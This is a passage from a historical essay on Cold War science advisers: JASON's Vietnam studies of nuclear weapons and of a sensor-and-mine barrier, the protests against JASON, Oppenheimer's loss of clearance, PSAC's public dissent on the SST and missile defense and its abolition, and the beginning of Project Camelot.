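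Dyson remembered no official reaction to the nuclear study, and Weinberg never learned of any effect it had. Deitchman was more hopeful. When he returned to the Pentagon that autumn, he heard no more talk of nuclear weapons and inferred that Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had put a stop to it. But he could not remember whether anyone had discussed the study with McNamara, and Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research director until about then, did not recall a briefing on it.

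JASON's report may have quieted talk of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam in 1966, but the idea came back in February 1968. While North Vietnamese troops were besieging the Marine base at Khe Sanh, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked for a study of nuclear options, as Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute pointed out when he interviewed Deitchman. Johnson was furious when he found out about the planning and stopped it, according to the defense news site 19FortyFive.

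### A barrier of mines and microphones

Many JASON members disliked the bombing of North Vietnam, which had begun in 1965 as Operation Rolling Thunder, and hoped to help the United States find a way out of it. George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's former science adviser, took their offer of help to McNamara, who asked for a study of several technical possibilities, including a fence across the trails from the North.

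The scientists first examined the bombing and reported that it had had "no measurable direct effect" on North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the South at its current level. The Pentagon's historians later wrote that, after such a condemnation, the group was "under some obligation to offer constructive alternatives". *Science Against The People* (Brown, Brown and colleagues, 1972), a pamphlet by antiwar scientists at Berkeley, reprinted these passages at length from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war.

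The alternative was a barrier across the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and paths that ran from North Vietnam through Laos into the South. *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues, 1966) proposed two zones, one against people on foot and one against trucks. In the foot zone, aircraft would scatter small "Gravel" mines over an area equal to a strip 100 kilometers long and 5 wide. They would also drop microphones, and perhaps aspirin-sized "button bomblets" that made a loud noise when stepped on. Patrol planes would listen day and night and, when the microphones picked up explosions, call in aircraft to drop cluster bombs and more mines. In the truck zone, microphones about a mile apart along the roads would do the same job.

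Each month the system would use 20 million Gravel mines, 10,000 clusters, 1,600 microphones and possibly 25 million button bomblets, and it would cost about $800 million a year. JASON expected the North Vietnamese to find countermeasures within months, such as sweeping the mines or fooling the microphones, so the Pentagon would have to keep improving the system. JASON wrote that it was pitting a technical system against "highly determined and ingenious human beings". Deitchman recalled telling McNamara that the chance of success was about one in twenty. McNamara decided to try it anyway, because the bombing did not seem to be working either.

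The authors hoped to save lives. They reasoned that if fewer soldiers and supplies reached the South, the large battles there would shrink and the war might taper off. They also chose remote country, with at most about 20 people to the square mile. But at that density, up to 15,000 people could have been living in the larger area from which they chose the minefield sites, and the mines would endanger villagers as well as soldiers. They described the porters on the trail as mostly local hill people, hired or forced into the work, and noted that the system would work against porters as well as troops.

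The evidence indicates that JASON designed the barrier, although Dyson later said that a separate group called "JASON East" had done so. The title page carries the name of the JASON Division, and Deitchman remembered sketching the basic scheme in one afternoon with five JASON members. Dyson may have been thinking of another group, which worked in parallel with JASON on a physical fence along the border.

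By late 1967, the part of the barrier aimed at trucks was operating in Laos as Igloo White, much as JASON had proposed. Jets dropped microphones and ground-vibration sensors, and patrol planes relayed the signals to a computer center in Thailand, where staff used them to plan air strikes. The pilots rarely saw what they were bombing. Soldiers also began placing sensors by hand, and Marines at Khe Sanh used them to aim their artillery.

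The barrier's designers had hoped it would replace the bombing of the North, but it did not. The physicist Marvin Goldberger, who had led JASON's steering committee until 1966, blamed the military for making it "an add on, and not a substitute". *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) recounts that Kistiakowsky, who had hoped the barrier would help end the war, was devastated by how the military used it and quietly resigned from government service.

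Goldberger's defense is only partly convincing. The military kept bombing the North, and JASON could not have stopped it, but the barrier always depended on bombing Laos. The original design called for 500 strike flights a month, and JASON presented it as a way to make better use of American air power. Some members also stayed with the project long after it was clear how it was being used. In 1971, a general told Congress that the office running the sensor program had planned to close until members of its scientific advisory committee asked the Pentagon to reconsider. He named six, and according to Brown and colleagues, three of them belonged to JASON, including its chairman, Harold Lewis. The office then received a new mission to develop sensors for use around the world.

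### How other scientists found out

By 1970, antiwar activists had obtained some IDA papers, including minutes of a 1967 JASON session on fighting insurgents in Thailand. According to the minutes, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann asked what effect "increasing police density or ear cutting or other negatives" would have on villagers' attitudes. Minutes are a poor guide to tone, and he may have been asking about the effects of brutality without recommending it, but the question looked terrible in print.

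In 1971 the *New York Times* published large parts of the Pentagon Papers, which named JASON, described the barrier and gave the monthly numbers of mines and cluster bombs. Several European physicists were unusually well placed to understand these details because they had worked for the Russell Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry into American war crimes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell had set up in 1966. According to Ienna and Turchetti's *JASON in Europe* (2023), two of them, Marcello Cini and Jean-Pierre Vigier, had investigated the weapons and concluded that fragmentation bombs did little damage to concrete or steel and mainly killed people. They now learned that fellow physicists had recommended 10,000 clusters of such bombs a month.

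On April 24, 1972, professors from about twenty New York colleges, along with students and other supporters, occupied the physics building at Columbia University, where several JASON members taught. They wanted JASON's members to renounce the group and, like Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, use what they knew to help end the war. They did not ask Columbia to fire anyone.

Two JASON members at Columbia, Henry Foley and Malvin Ruderman, replied in a full page of the student newspaper. They wrote that members chose their own problems, that JASON had condemned the bombing and that military research would continue without them. The occupiers answered in Science for the People's *Hasten, Jason, Guard the Nation* (1972). They quoted IDA's annual reports to show that JASON had worked on Vietnam for years, not just in 1966. They also argued that JASON had rejected the bombing because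 it was ineffective, not because it was cruel. They were right about JASON's wording, but that proves little about its members' motives. The nuclear report also left ethics out, though the scientists who wrote it were appalled by the idea of using the weapons.

The confrontations in Europe were angrier. Gell-Mann went to the Collège de France in Paris on June 13 to lecture on quarks. About a hundred people questioned him about JASON and the bombing. He said, "I am not free to answer," and left the hall within twenty minutes. Weinrub (1972) collected the protesters' leaflets and statements in *European Confrontation Spoils Jason’s Summer Vacation*. On one poster, protesters told physicists not to let the "war professors" speak of pure physics until those professors had denounced their part in JASON and publicly condemned American war crimes.

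In July, students at a summer school in Corsica wrote the same demand on the blackboard before a lecture by Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist. Twenty of the thirty students then present had already signed a protest against JASON. Drell walked out. The director agreed with him that forcing a political discussion before a lecture violated academic freedom, and closed the school a week early. In September, about 300 people confronted five JASON physicists at a conference in Trieste. One of the five, Eugene Wigner, told them he took their accusations as compliments. Another was Weinberg, who had wanted nothing to do with the war and had helped write the report against nuclear weapons.

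How many scientists shared the protesters' view is unclear. At a summer school on the history of physics in Varenna, Italy, almost all of the roughly sixty participants, including the president of the European Physical Society, signed a statement condemning colleagues who had willingly taken part in the war. When activists took the same statement to a large physics conference in Illinois, only 21 of more than 700 people signed it, and most of the signers were European. Weinrub suggested that American physicists feared JASON's influence or served on similar committees themselves. Some may simply have disagreed with it or thought a physics meeting was the wrong place for it.

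In December, the Berkeley pamphlet published members' names along with the fullest public account of their work. Lewis accused the activists of ignoring "minimal standards of human decency" and said anonymous callers had threatened members' children. Charles Schwartz and Martin Brown, two of the pamphlet's contributors, replied that the suffering in Asia justified printing the names. Publishing the names let colleagues hold members to account, which JASON's secrecy had prevented. But accountability does not excuse threatening children, and the threats made it easier for JASON's defenders to treat its members as victims.

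### A defense that nobody could read

"Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia" harmed the four scientists who wrote it because its title became public while its contents stayed secret. Anyone who saw only the title and their names would think it was a plan to use nuclear weapons. Gomer lost a prospective student in 1968, when a young man at Columbia announced publicly that he could not work with someone who had taken part in such a study. Dyson had trouble with colleagues in France and Italy for the same reason.

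Dyson eventually defended himself in public after five French and Italian physicists criticized JASON in an open letter to the magazine *Physics Today*. He replied that his own part had been to advise against nuclear weapons and that he was proud of it. Readers could not check this until the report became public, with some passages deleted, on March 9, 2003, as Kucia reported in *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam*. The Pentagon had taken 19 years to answer the Nautilus Institute's request for it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*. Dyson thought the deletions were small and reasonable, since they mostly concerned the weight and power of the weapons. This suggests that the Pentagon could have released most of the argument much earlier, when it would have helped the authors.

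Full disclosure would not have satisfied the protesters, though. They argued that even if JASON's members had helped to prevent a nuclear attack, they shared the guilt for the war because of what they had recommended instead.

### Did the insiders prevent anything worse?

Members defended themselves by arguing that somebody has to advise the military from the inside. Dyson had worked for the British bomber force in the Second World War and concluded that "the worse it was the more I needed to talk to them". The nuclear report supports him up to a point. It relied on secret war games and weapons data that no protester could have seen, and it addressed the generals in military terms. The only harm anyone has identified from it was to its authors' reputations.

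"Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia" acknowledged that military experts and the public already widely agreed with its conclusion that using nuclear weapons there would not be worth the political damage. The report was a sensible precaution that took little effort, but nobody can show that it was needed.

The study of the bombing is better evidence of influence. The Pentagon's historians thought that JASON's work had had "a powerful and perhaps decisive influence in McNamara's mind". But the bombing continued. The scientists told John McNaughton, one of McNamara's closest aides, that the data were too poor to show whether the strategy was working. According to Deitchman, McNaughton complained that they had failed to prove it was a winning strategy, and he did not take the poor data as a reason to rethink it.

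The European critics called JASON's influence an illusion and argued that the Pentagon had drawn the scientists into approving weapons that killed civilians. The Pentagon historians' remark about "some obligation" supports their argument, because JASON felt it owed McNamara an alternative after telling him that his bombing was failing. Foley and Ruderman quoted the remark in JASON's defense, but the occupiers at Columbia seized on it because it implied that members could oppose one weapon only by supplying another. The nuclear report did oppose one weapon without proposing another, but hardly anyone had formally asked for that advice, whereas McNamara was waiting for an answer about the fence.

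Brown and colleagues said that JASON's ingenuity had contributed "decisively" to prolonging the war. But they also described how easily the enemy could fool some of the sensors (a pail of urine left in the forest registered as a platoon on one airborne detector) and how North Vietnam sent tanks into the South in 1972 despite Igloo White. A system that worked so badly could hardly have had a decisive military effect. The pamphlet's better argument is that sensors and bombers let the United States keep fighting with fewer American soldiers, and so with less pressure at home to leave. This is plausible, but President Nixon had other reasons to continue the war and other aircraft to do it with, and the pamphlet offers no way to separate JASON's contribution from these other factors.

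Deitchman claimed nearly the opposite. He said the sensors had been "very instrumental" in ending the siege of Khe Sanh, and that nuclear weapons would have been superfluous with so much conventional firepower there. If he was right, the barrier may have done more than the nuclear report to keep nuclear weapons out of Vietnam. But he helped design the barrier, and Johnson's opposition alone would explain why nuclear weapons weren't used.

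The charge that JASON lent the war respectability needs some qualification, because in 1966 hardly anyone outside the government knew about its work. Only three officials received copies of the summer's report. Within the government, though, its prestige mattered. The Pentagon's historians called the scientists "the cream of the scholarly community in technical fields" and noted that they were not among the administration's vocal academic critics. McNamara used the scientists' barrier plan to override the Joint Chiefs, who feared it would take money from their own programs. By 1969, General William Westmoreland was publicly crediting scientists with the success of the new methods.

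Critics preferred to work from outside, but their record was mixed too. Ienna and Turchetti credit the Russell Tribunal with forcing Johnson's government to respond to its charges and strengthening opposition to the war in Europe. Other scholars have thought its verdicts biased, and it did not stop the bombing either. Still, its physicists could publish and defend their findings openly, and other scientists could point out any errors.

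The nuclear report and the barrier study differed largely in what the sponsor could do with them. The Pentagon could ignore or hide the nuclear report, but it could not have turned a detailed account of why nuclear weapons would fail into a reason to use them. The barrier study provided a design, so McNamara and the generals could build the parts they liked, keep the bombing it was supposed to replace and use the sensors wherever they wanted. Members could not take the design back, though they could still object or resign, as Kistiakowsky did.

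### Who left, and who kept paying

Dyson recalled that a number of JASON's members resigned. He named the astronomer Edwin Salpeter, who no longer wanted any association with the government, and agreed when his interviewer suggested Weinberg and the physicist Francis Low as others who had left. Dyson respected those who resigned but stayed himself, partly because he felt innocent and thought that resigning would make him look guilty.

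The loss of standing is harder to measure. Gell-Mann and Drell could not give ordinary physics lectures in parts of Europe, and the attacks left members feeling under siege. In 1981, the American Physical Society surveyed nuclear physicists about how attitudes to science had changed. They agreed almost unanimously that physicists' prestige had suffered greatly during the Vietnam years, and Bridger quotes them blaming the war and "vocal activist groups", among other things. The survey was about physicists in general, many of whom had never advised the Pentagon.

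JASON kept its sponsors, and the Pentagon's research agency continued to fund the group for another thirty years, until the quarrel over new members in 2002. Students' distrust of JASON in Corsica gave the Pentagon little reason to drop the group. The Pentagon had received the studies it wanted, and the members who stayed had kept its secrets, even when saying a little about the nuclear report might have spared them much abuse.

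## What happened to advisers who opposed government policy?

JASON's members kept their sponsors partly by keeping their objections secret. Secrecy did not protect J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the Second World War. In a secret 1949 report, he advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, and in 1954 he lost his security clearance. In 1969, members of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) took their objections to an antimissile system and a supersonic airliner to Congress. President Nixon abolished the committee in early 1973.

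### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

In September 1949, President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the American weapons program, asked its General Advisory Committee whether to respond with a crash program for a hydrogen bomb. The president appointed the committee's nine members, and Oppenheimer chaired it. Eight of the nine met at the end of October, and all advised against the program.

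The committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. It opposed the bomb because the weapon's power had no upper limit and its use would inevitably kill civilians on a vast scale. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and that the country should never build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other countries to renounce it too. The committee recommended giving the military more atomic bombs of the existing kind, including smaller ones for the battlefield.

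Most of the AEC's commissioners also opposed the crash program. But one of them, Lewis Strauss, campaigned hard for the hydrogen bomb, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted it. On January 31, 1950, Truman ordered the work to continue. Oppenheimer dropped his technical objections in 1951, when Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design.

Oppenheimer's committee had put its moral objections in writing, unlike the JASON physicists who wrote about nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Officials later used Oppenheimer's opposition as evidence that he was a security risk.

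### How a clearance became a penalty

In November 1953, William Borden, a former congressional staff director, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secrets. Strauss, who by then chaired the AEC, let him choose between resigning as a consultant and contesting the charges, and he contested them. Most of the charges concerned his Communist friends and relatives in the 1930s and 1940s. The last was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman's decision, and had discouraged other scientists from working on it.

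A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. It found him loyal and unusually discreet with secrets, but two members voted against reinstating his security clearance. One of their four reasons was his conduct over the hydrogen bomb, which they called "sufficiently disturbing" to raise a doubt about employing him again. They thought other scientists would have joined the program sooner if he had shown more enthusiasm for it.

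The AEC upheld the result by four votes to one on June 29, a day before Oppenheimer's consulting contract expired. Its majority said the decision rested on his character and associations, not his opinions about the bomb. This had some basis. Oppenheimer admitted that in 1943 he had lied to security officers about a friend, Haakon Chevalier, who had told him of a way to pass information to the Soviets. He had also visited Chevalier in Paris in December 1953. But the AEC had known about the lie in 1947, when it reviewed his file and let him keep his clearance. Since then, he had given unwelcome advice and made an enemy of Strauss.

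The AEC could have stopped consulting Oppenheimer without taking away his clearance. Rabi told the board, "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period." Losing a clearance is a much heavier penalty than being dropped from a committee, because it shuts the adviser out of secret work at every agency and shows the public that the government does not trust him.

Clearance hearings also favor the government. An order that Eisenhower signed in 1953 made officials ask whether employing a person was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", so any serious doubt counted against him, even without proof that he had leaked anything. Oppenheimer's lawyer had no clearance and could not read the secret evidence, while the AEC's lawyer could. The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed reports to the AEC. Vannevar Bush, who had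 run American military research during the war, told the board that it should never have agreed to judge a man "because he expressed strong opinions".

Oppenheimer died in 1967 without regaining his clearance. In December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the AEC's weapons work, vacated the 1954 decision. She found that the AEC had broken its own rules and that more evidence of bias had emerged since. Her order dealt with the unfairness of the process and did not decide whether he should have kept his clearance.

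### Did scientists stop advising?

Many physicists were furious about the verdict against Oppenheimer, and hundreds of people at Los Alamos signed protests. Teller had testified that he would feel "more secure" with public matters in other hands, and many colleagues shunned him for years. The hearing probably damaged Teller's reputation among physicists more than it damaged Oppenheimer's.

Leading scientists kept advising, however. Eisenhower met his Scientific Advisory Committee on March 27, 1954, about two weeks before the hearing opened. *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee* (Garwin, 2012) describes how the meeting led to a 42-man panel on the danger of surprise attack, which reported a year later and proposed the U-2 spy plane. Rabi and the physicist Lee DuBridge, who had both opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, each chaired the advisory committee during the 1950s.

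The Oppenheimer hearing's effect on what advisers were willing to say is harder to measure. Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser from 1959, said that hardly any scientist with access to secrets spoke publicly about security in the late 1950s and early 1960s. He was speaking with his successor, Jerome Wiesner, in a conversation that The Harvard Crimson published in January 1972. Kistiakowsky had "vague qualms" even about testifying for the 1963 test ban treaty, although the administration had asked him to. Oppenheimer's fate may have made scientists cautious, but they also had less reason to go to the newspapers because the president was listening to them.

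### PSAC's access to the president

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Eisenhower moved the committee into the White House and renamed it PSAC. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired it and became the president's full-time science adviser. Its 18 members met two days a month, and about a dozen panels of 10 to 15 people did the detailed work. Stever (2002), a later science adviser, writes in his memoir *Tumult* that Killian and PSAC were virtually the only people in the White House working on national security. They recommended improvements to missiles and helped create NASA. On PSAC's advice, Eisenhower declined to deploy an early antimissile system. Kistiakowsky recalled that PSAC fought the Pentagon over such proposals entirely in secret.

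Advisers found it easier to oppose government agencies when they agreed with the president. Presidents routinely chose science advisers whose politics resembled their own, according to *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, a chapter of a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel. Eisenhower and Kennedy both wanted a nuclear test ban, and the President's Science Advisory Committee helped them resist the Pentagon and Atomic Energy Commission experts who predicted that a ban would be disastrous.

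The chapter's main success story is PSAC's study of pesticides. In 1962, Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist in his first term on the committee, gave the other members copies of Rachel Carson's magazine articles on the subject and pressed for an investigation. A panel studied the issue for eight months and questioned Carson for most of a day. It concluded that the government should aim to eliminate long-lasting, toxic pesticides such as DDT. The recommendation went against the Agriculture Department and the chemical industry, but Kennedy liked the report, published it in May 1963 and told agencies to act on it.

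PSAC and the White House drifted apart under President Johnson. Wiesner said PSAC members had opposed Johnson on the crewed space program and the supersonic airliner, and that Vietnam made the tension worse. In 1967, Secretary of Defense McNamara brought every past and present science adviser and Pentagon research director to tell Johnson what they thought of building an antimissile system. All opposed it except John Foster, the research director at the time.

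That September, McNamara announced a "light" system against Chinese missiles anyway. In the same speech, he cited the scientists' unanimous opposition to a heavy system against Soviet missiles, but did not mention that all of them except Foster had also opposed the light one. Listeners could easily have concluded that the experts had approved his plan.

### The Garwin report

Early in 1969, Nixon asked DuBridge, his science adviser, for an independent assessment of the supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that the government was paying industry to develop. DuBridge had Garwin chair a panel of experts. The panel recommended that the government withdraw its support, but in September Nixon decided to go ahead.

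Representative Henry Reuss spent months trying to get the report. In April 1970, DuBridge refused, writing that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the report was "highly critical" of the program. In May, John Ehrlichman, another Nixon aide, also refused, because the report contained opinions and recommendations prepared for the president. The letters gave Congress a misleading account of the panel's advice and no way to check it.

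Two environmentalists then sued for the report under the Freedom of Information Act. The case depended on the legal status of the Office of Science and Technology, which Kennedy had created in 1962. DuBridge ran the office and had to answer to Congress as its director, but he was also the president's confidential adviser. The trial judge held that the office was part of the president's staff and that the report was a presidential document. In April 1971, the D.C. Circuit disagreed. Chief Judge Bazelon (1971), in *Gary A. Soucie et al., Appellants v. Edward E. David, Jr*, ruled that the office was an agency in its own right and that the report was one of its records. He wrote that the law could protect the panel's policy advice, but not its factual findings unless the two were "inextricably intertwined" or releasing the facts would expose officials' deliberations.

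The court told the trial judge to decide which parts of the report the government could withhold, rather than ordering its release, but the White House released it that August. This ended the lawsuit, according to *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1971). The lawsuit established that outsiders could sometimes obtain such a report, but it was too slow to inform the vote in Congress, which had stopped funding the airliner in March.

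### Members testify in public

Garwin criticized the SST airliner at length to three congressional committees before Congress had seen the report. He pointed out that its engines would be extremely loud around airports and that technical setbacks had compromised the design. He did not discuss the report itself.

Having opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 could still count against a scientist twenty years later. Some supporters of the supersonic transport saw testimony against the plane as part of a pattern. *The Supersonic Transport* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) quotes one who accused the critics of "scare techniques" like those that "some of the same people" had used against the bomb.

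The dispute over missile defense was larger. In March 1969, Nixon announced Safeguard, a modified version of Johnson's system that would protect missile bases instead of cities. According to Garwin, PSAC members asked DuBridge whether they should resign before testifying about it. DuBridge asked Nixon and reported back that they should stay, because Congress ought to have their personal views.

For years, a PSAC panel had told presidents in top secret memos that an enemy could defeat the army's proposed defenses by using countermeasures, changing tactics or firing enough warheads. Congress now heard similar objections in public from former PSAC members and consultants, and from former science advisers including Killian and Kistiakowsky. One senator said he could not find a former presidential science adviser who favored deployment.

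The administration had trouble finding scientists who would defend the Safeguard missile defense system on technical grounds. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird promised senators a list of independent scientists and named eight. The senators invited four. One declined because he thought his opinions would be "dangerously unqualified". The other three supported Safeguard, but mainly because they favored missile defense in general, and they did not try to rebut the technical objections.

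Officials also used the names of scientists who disagreed with them. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky contradicted Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard, who had misused his name. Sidney Drell, who had served on a Pentagon committee that reviewed Safeguard, told Congress that Foster had credited the committee with recommendations it had not made. Primack and von Hippel (1974) write in *The Advisor's Dilemma* that such contradictions were rare. In the cases they studied, advisers openly contradicted officials only when the officials had misrepresented them by name.

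The public campaign nearly stopped Safeguard in August 1969, when the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment against deploying it. In 1972, Wiesner estimated that the critics had kept the system to "a modest waste of money", a couple of billion dollars instead of 40 or 50 billion. A treaty with the Soviet Union limited missile defenses that year, though the critics were hardly the only cause. By contrast, PSAC's yearly secret memos had not kept Johnson or Nixon from choosing to deploy such defenses.

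### Why did Nixon abolish the committee?

At a meeting in late 1972 about how to improve their relations with the president, PSAC's members learned that they had lost their jobs. "We've been fired," the physicist Luis Alvarez told Stever on his way out. In January 1973, Nixon announced a plan that also abolished the Office of Science and Technology. Congress had 60 days to object and didn't.

The usual explanation is that Nixon was punishing PSAC for the public testimony. Stever accepts this as an immediate reason but calls it simplistic to blame the antimissile dispute alone. He points out that PSAC had been losing influence for a decade. Kennedy enlarged the National Security Council staff, which took over many of the military questions that had built PSAC's reputation. The science adviser was left with subjects such as food, energy and the environment, where clear technical answers were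 rarer and the politics were harder.

Garwin saw the same decline from inside. In a letter of December 1969, he described a meeting with Chester Cooper, who had worked on Vietnam for the president's national security adviser. Cooper had never heard of PSAC, even though three of its panels were deeply involved in the war at the time and it met in the building where he worked.

Nixon may also have abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) because he wanted a smaller White House. The same plan abolished the Office of Emergency Preparedness and the National Aeronautics and Space Council, whose members had not campaigned against his weapons programs. But wanting a smaller staff does not explain why his aides so firmly rejected any replacement. Stever, who directed the National Science Foundation, told them in January 1973 that the president still needed something like PSAC, and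 they said it was out of the question. He recalls that the committee's name was "anathema" to the White House.

Some of the hostility was toward academic physicists as a group. In August 1974, two weeks after Nixon resigned, White House aide Clay Whitehead helped draw up a list of scientists for President Ford to meet. Whitehead (1974) wanted Ford to hear from more than the "academic physicist-dominated science establishment", and admitted that relations had become "a bit strained since we did away with the Science Adviser".

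PSAC's secret advice had also made enemies. Garwin quotes a note that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote on an aide's memo: "We must get PSAC out of strategy." Garwin presents it as a reaction to the panel's classified reports on missile defense, not to anyone's testimony. The Nixon White House still used PSAC when it wanted to. Kissinger asked for a PSAC study of chemical and biological weapons, and Nixon then surprised the panel by renouncing all offensive biological weapons. When the panel asked whether this included toxins, he renounced those as well.

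It seems most likely that the testimony and the unwelcome secret reports gave Nixon's staff a motive to abolish PSAC, and that the committee's shrinking role made this easy. The delay is consistent with this explanation, since Nixon kept the committee for more than three years after the antimissile hearings and abolished it only after winning a second term. No document shows how much each cause mattered, and Garwin, one of the dissenters, says only that the conflict over missile defense "probably contributed".

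The abolition of PSAC left the president without a strong source of military advice outside the Pentagon. Nixon gave the title of science adviser to Stever, who already had a full-time job, and promised that Stever would deal with secret security matters. A year later, Killian told Congress that the adviser was not dealing with defense at all. Killian was "deeply troubled" that nobody free of rivalries between the armed services was evaluating very expensive new weapons. Ford restored a White House science office in 1976 but did not bring back PSAC.

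### Whom should an adviser serve?

The case for confidential advice is stronger than Nixon's behavior suggests. In the lawsuit over the Garwin report, Judge Malcolm Wilkey agreed with Bazelon's result but wrote separately to defend confidentiality. He made the usual argument that it keeps advice frank, and added that voters hold the president responsible for a decision whether the advice was good or bad.

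Killian, who had himself testified against the antimissile system, told Congress that any new science council should give the president its "undivided support and loyalty". The White House filed his written answers, from August 1974, with Whitehead's memo. A president who expects his advisers to campaign against him will probably stop consulting them or choose more obedient ones, and either would harm the public.

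Primack and von Hippel reply that science advisers owe their first loyalty to the nation, not to the administration they advise. They reject the comparison to a lawyer with a client because both sides in a lawsuit have lawyers, while on many technical questions the government has nearly all the experts. They also think that elections every four years are too weak a check. They would presumably tell Wilkey that voters can't hold a president responsible for a technical decision if his staff misdescribe the evidence for it.

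Many advisers who disagree with a policy stay quiet to protect their influence. Primack and von Hippel argue that these advisers are realistic about what they could achieve now but overestimate what they will achieve later. Each time an adviser lets officials mislead the public, the public becomes less able to hold those officials to account, so the influence the adviser hoped to protect may shrink.

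The case histories in *Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) include pesticides, a weedkiller used in Vietnam, artificial sweeteners and reactor safety. Primack and von Hippel report that in every case officials ignored or publicly misrepresented much of the most important technical advice, and that what scientists did in public affected the outcome much more than confidential advice did.

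The second finding is weaker than it looks, because Primack and von Hippel studied issues that had become national controversies after private advice failed to settle them. Their sample would miss cases where private advice worked. Kistiakowsky, for example, helped to stop an earlier proposal for a supersonic airliner around 1960 without a public fight. The finding about misrepresentation is stronger, because anyone can compare the Garwin report and the records of the antimissile hearings with what officials said.

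Primack and von Hippel propose two rules. An adviser must tell the public about government policies that may threaten its health and welfare, and must speak out when officials obstruct debate by misrepresenting or suppressing information. The first rule is so broad that almost any weapons program could qualify, and each adviser would have to decide alone which ones did. The second is easier to defend, since it applies only after an official has said something misleading, and the adviser can often point to the exact statement.

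In 1971, the Operations Research Society of America, whose members often worked for the military, told them to report their results only to a study's sponsor unless they had permission to share them more widely. The society issued these guidelines while attacking the testimony of scientists who had opposed the antimissile system. Primack and von Hippel preferred the ethics code that Congress had adopted for government employees in 1958, which put loyalty to country above loyalty to "persons, party, or Government department".

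### Does Garwin's practice solve the problem?

Garwin tried to serve both the president and the public. He advised the president confidentially, then told Congress and the public what he thought, drawing on public information and without revealing his advice. Wilkey wrote that there was nothing improper in such testimony as long as the scientist did not explain exactly what he had told the president. He also thought the testimony made the lawsuit unnecessary, because the facts about the SST were already available.

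Opposing policy in public took some stubbornness even when no secrets were involved. In 1968, Garwin and the physicist Hans Bethe published an article against the antimissile system in *Scientific American*, based on a talk they had given the previous December. Bethe said he spent the ten days before the talk phoning Pentagon officials to urge them to clear it, and that Foster gave up a Saturday golf game to clear it himself. Garwin said he had sent Foster his text "for comment, not clearance".

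This largely answers Wilkey's worry about frankness, because a president can ask Garwin anything without fear that Garwin will quote the conversation. It does not give Killian the undivided loyalty he wanted, because when the chairman of a president's panel tells Congress that the airliner is a bad idea, everyone can guess what the panel concluded. Nixon had apparently agreed to the antimissile testimony, and he kept using PSAC for other work that year. A president can therefore use advisers who oppose him in public, but nothing obliged Nixon to keep doing so.

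Staying quiet in public would not necessarily have protected these advisers, though. Kissinger wanted PSAC out of strategy because of its secret advice, and the AEC punished Oppenheimer partly for a secret report. If advisers can also lose their positions for confidential dissent, they gain less from public silence than Killian's argument assumes.

Advisers' ability to argue against a policy in public also depended on how much information was already public. Anyone could discuss airport noise, and Bethe and Garwin could explain decoys without revealing secrets. In 1949, the General Advisory Committee could hardly have made its case from public information, because almost everything about the hydrogen bomb was secret. When Bethe wrote about the bomb for *Scientific American* in 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission made the magazine destroy 3,000 copies.

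Garwin also could not correct a false account of the report without revealing his advice. DuBridge denied that the panel had been highly critical, and his denial stood for 16 months. Drell went further than Garwin and told Congress that his committee had not made the recommendations that Foster attributed to it. He disclosed only as much of the committee's advice as he needed to correct Foster's statement.

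## Why did Project Camelot fail?

The US Army began Project Camelot in 1964, recruiting sociologists, political scientists and anthropologists to predict revolts in developing countries and show governments how to prevent them. Secretary of Defense McNamara canceled it on July 8, 1965, before the research had properly begun. A consultant had hidden the Army's role from scholars in Chile, and the State Department used the resulting scandal in its quarrel with the Pentagon.

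### A plan to predict revolutions

The Army set up the Special Operations Research Office (SORO) at American University in Washington in 1956. At first, its staff wrote handbooks for troops going overseas. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy gave the Army a larger part in counterinsurgency, the effort to prevent or defeat armed revolts, and SORO began to study guerrilla warfare and social change, according to Hunt's *Project Camelot and Military Sponsorship of Social Science Research* (2007).

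SORO described Camelot's aims to scholars in a letter dated December 4, 1964 (reprinted in Horowitz, 1967, *Project Camelot and Chile*). SORO wanted to find ways to assess a country's potential for "internal war", to identify what a government could do to relieve the conditions that caused it, and to learn whether a system could be built to collect the information these tasks required. The letter named the Army and the Pentagon as sponsors. SORO expected to spend about $1.5 million a year for three to four years, probably with a focus on Latin America.

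*Counterinsurgency on Contract* (Rohde, 2007) reconstructs the project's design from SORO's planning papers. Researchers would build a model of how societies fall into violence and test it against 21 conflicts since 1940. They would then study five countries that seemed close to revolution, and finally test the model's predictions on a single country. SORO planned for 140 person-years of professional work and at least 40 reports by July 1968. It would have been the largest social science project in the United States since the Second World War.

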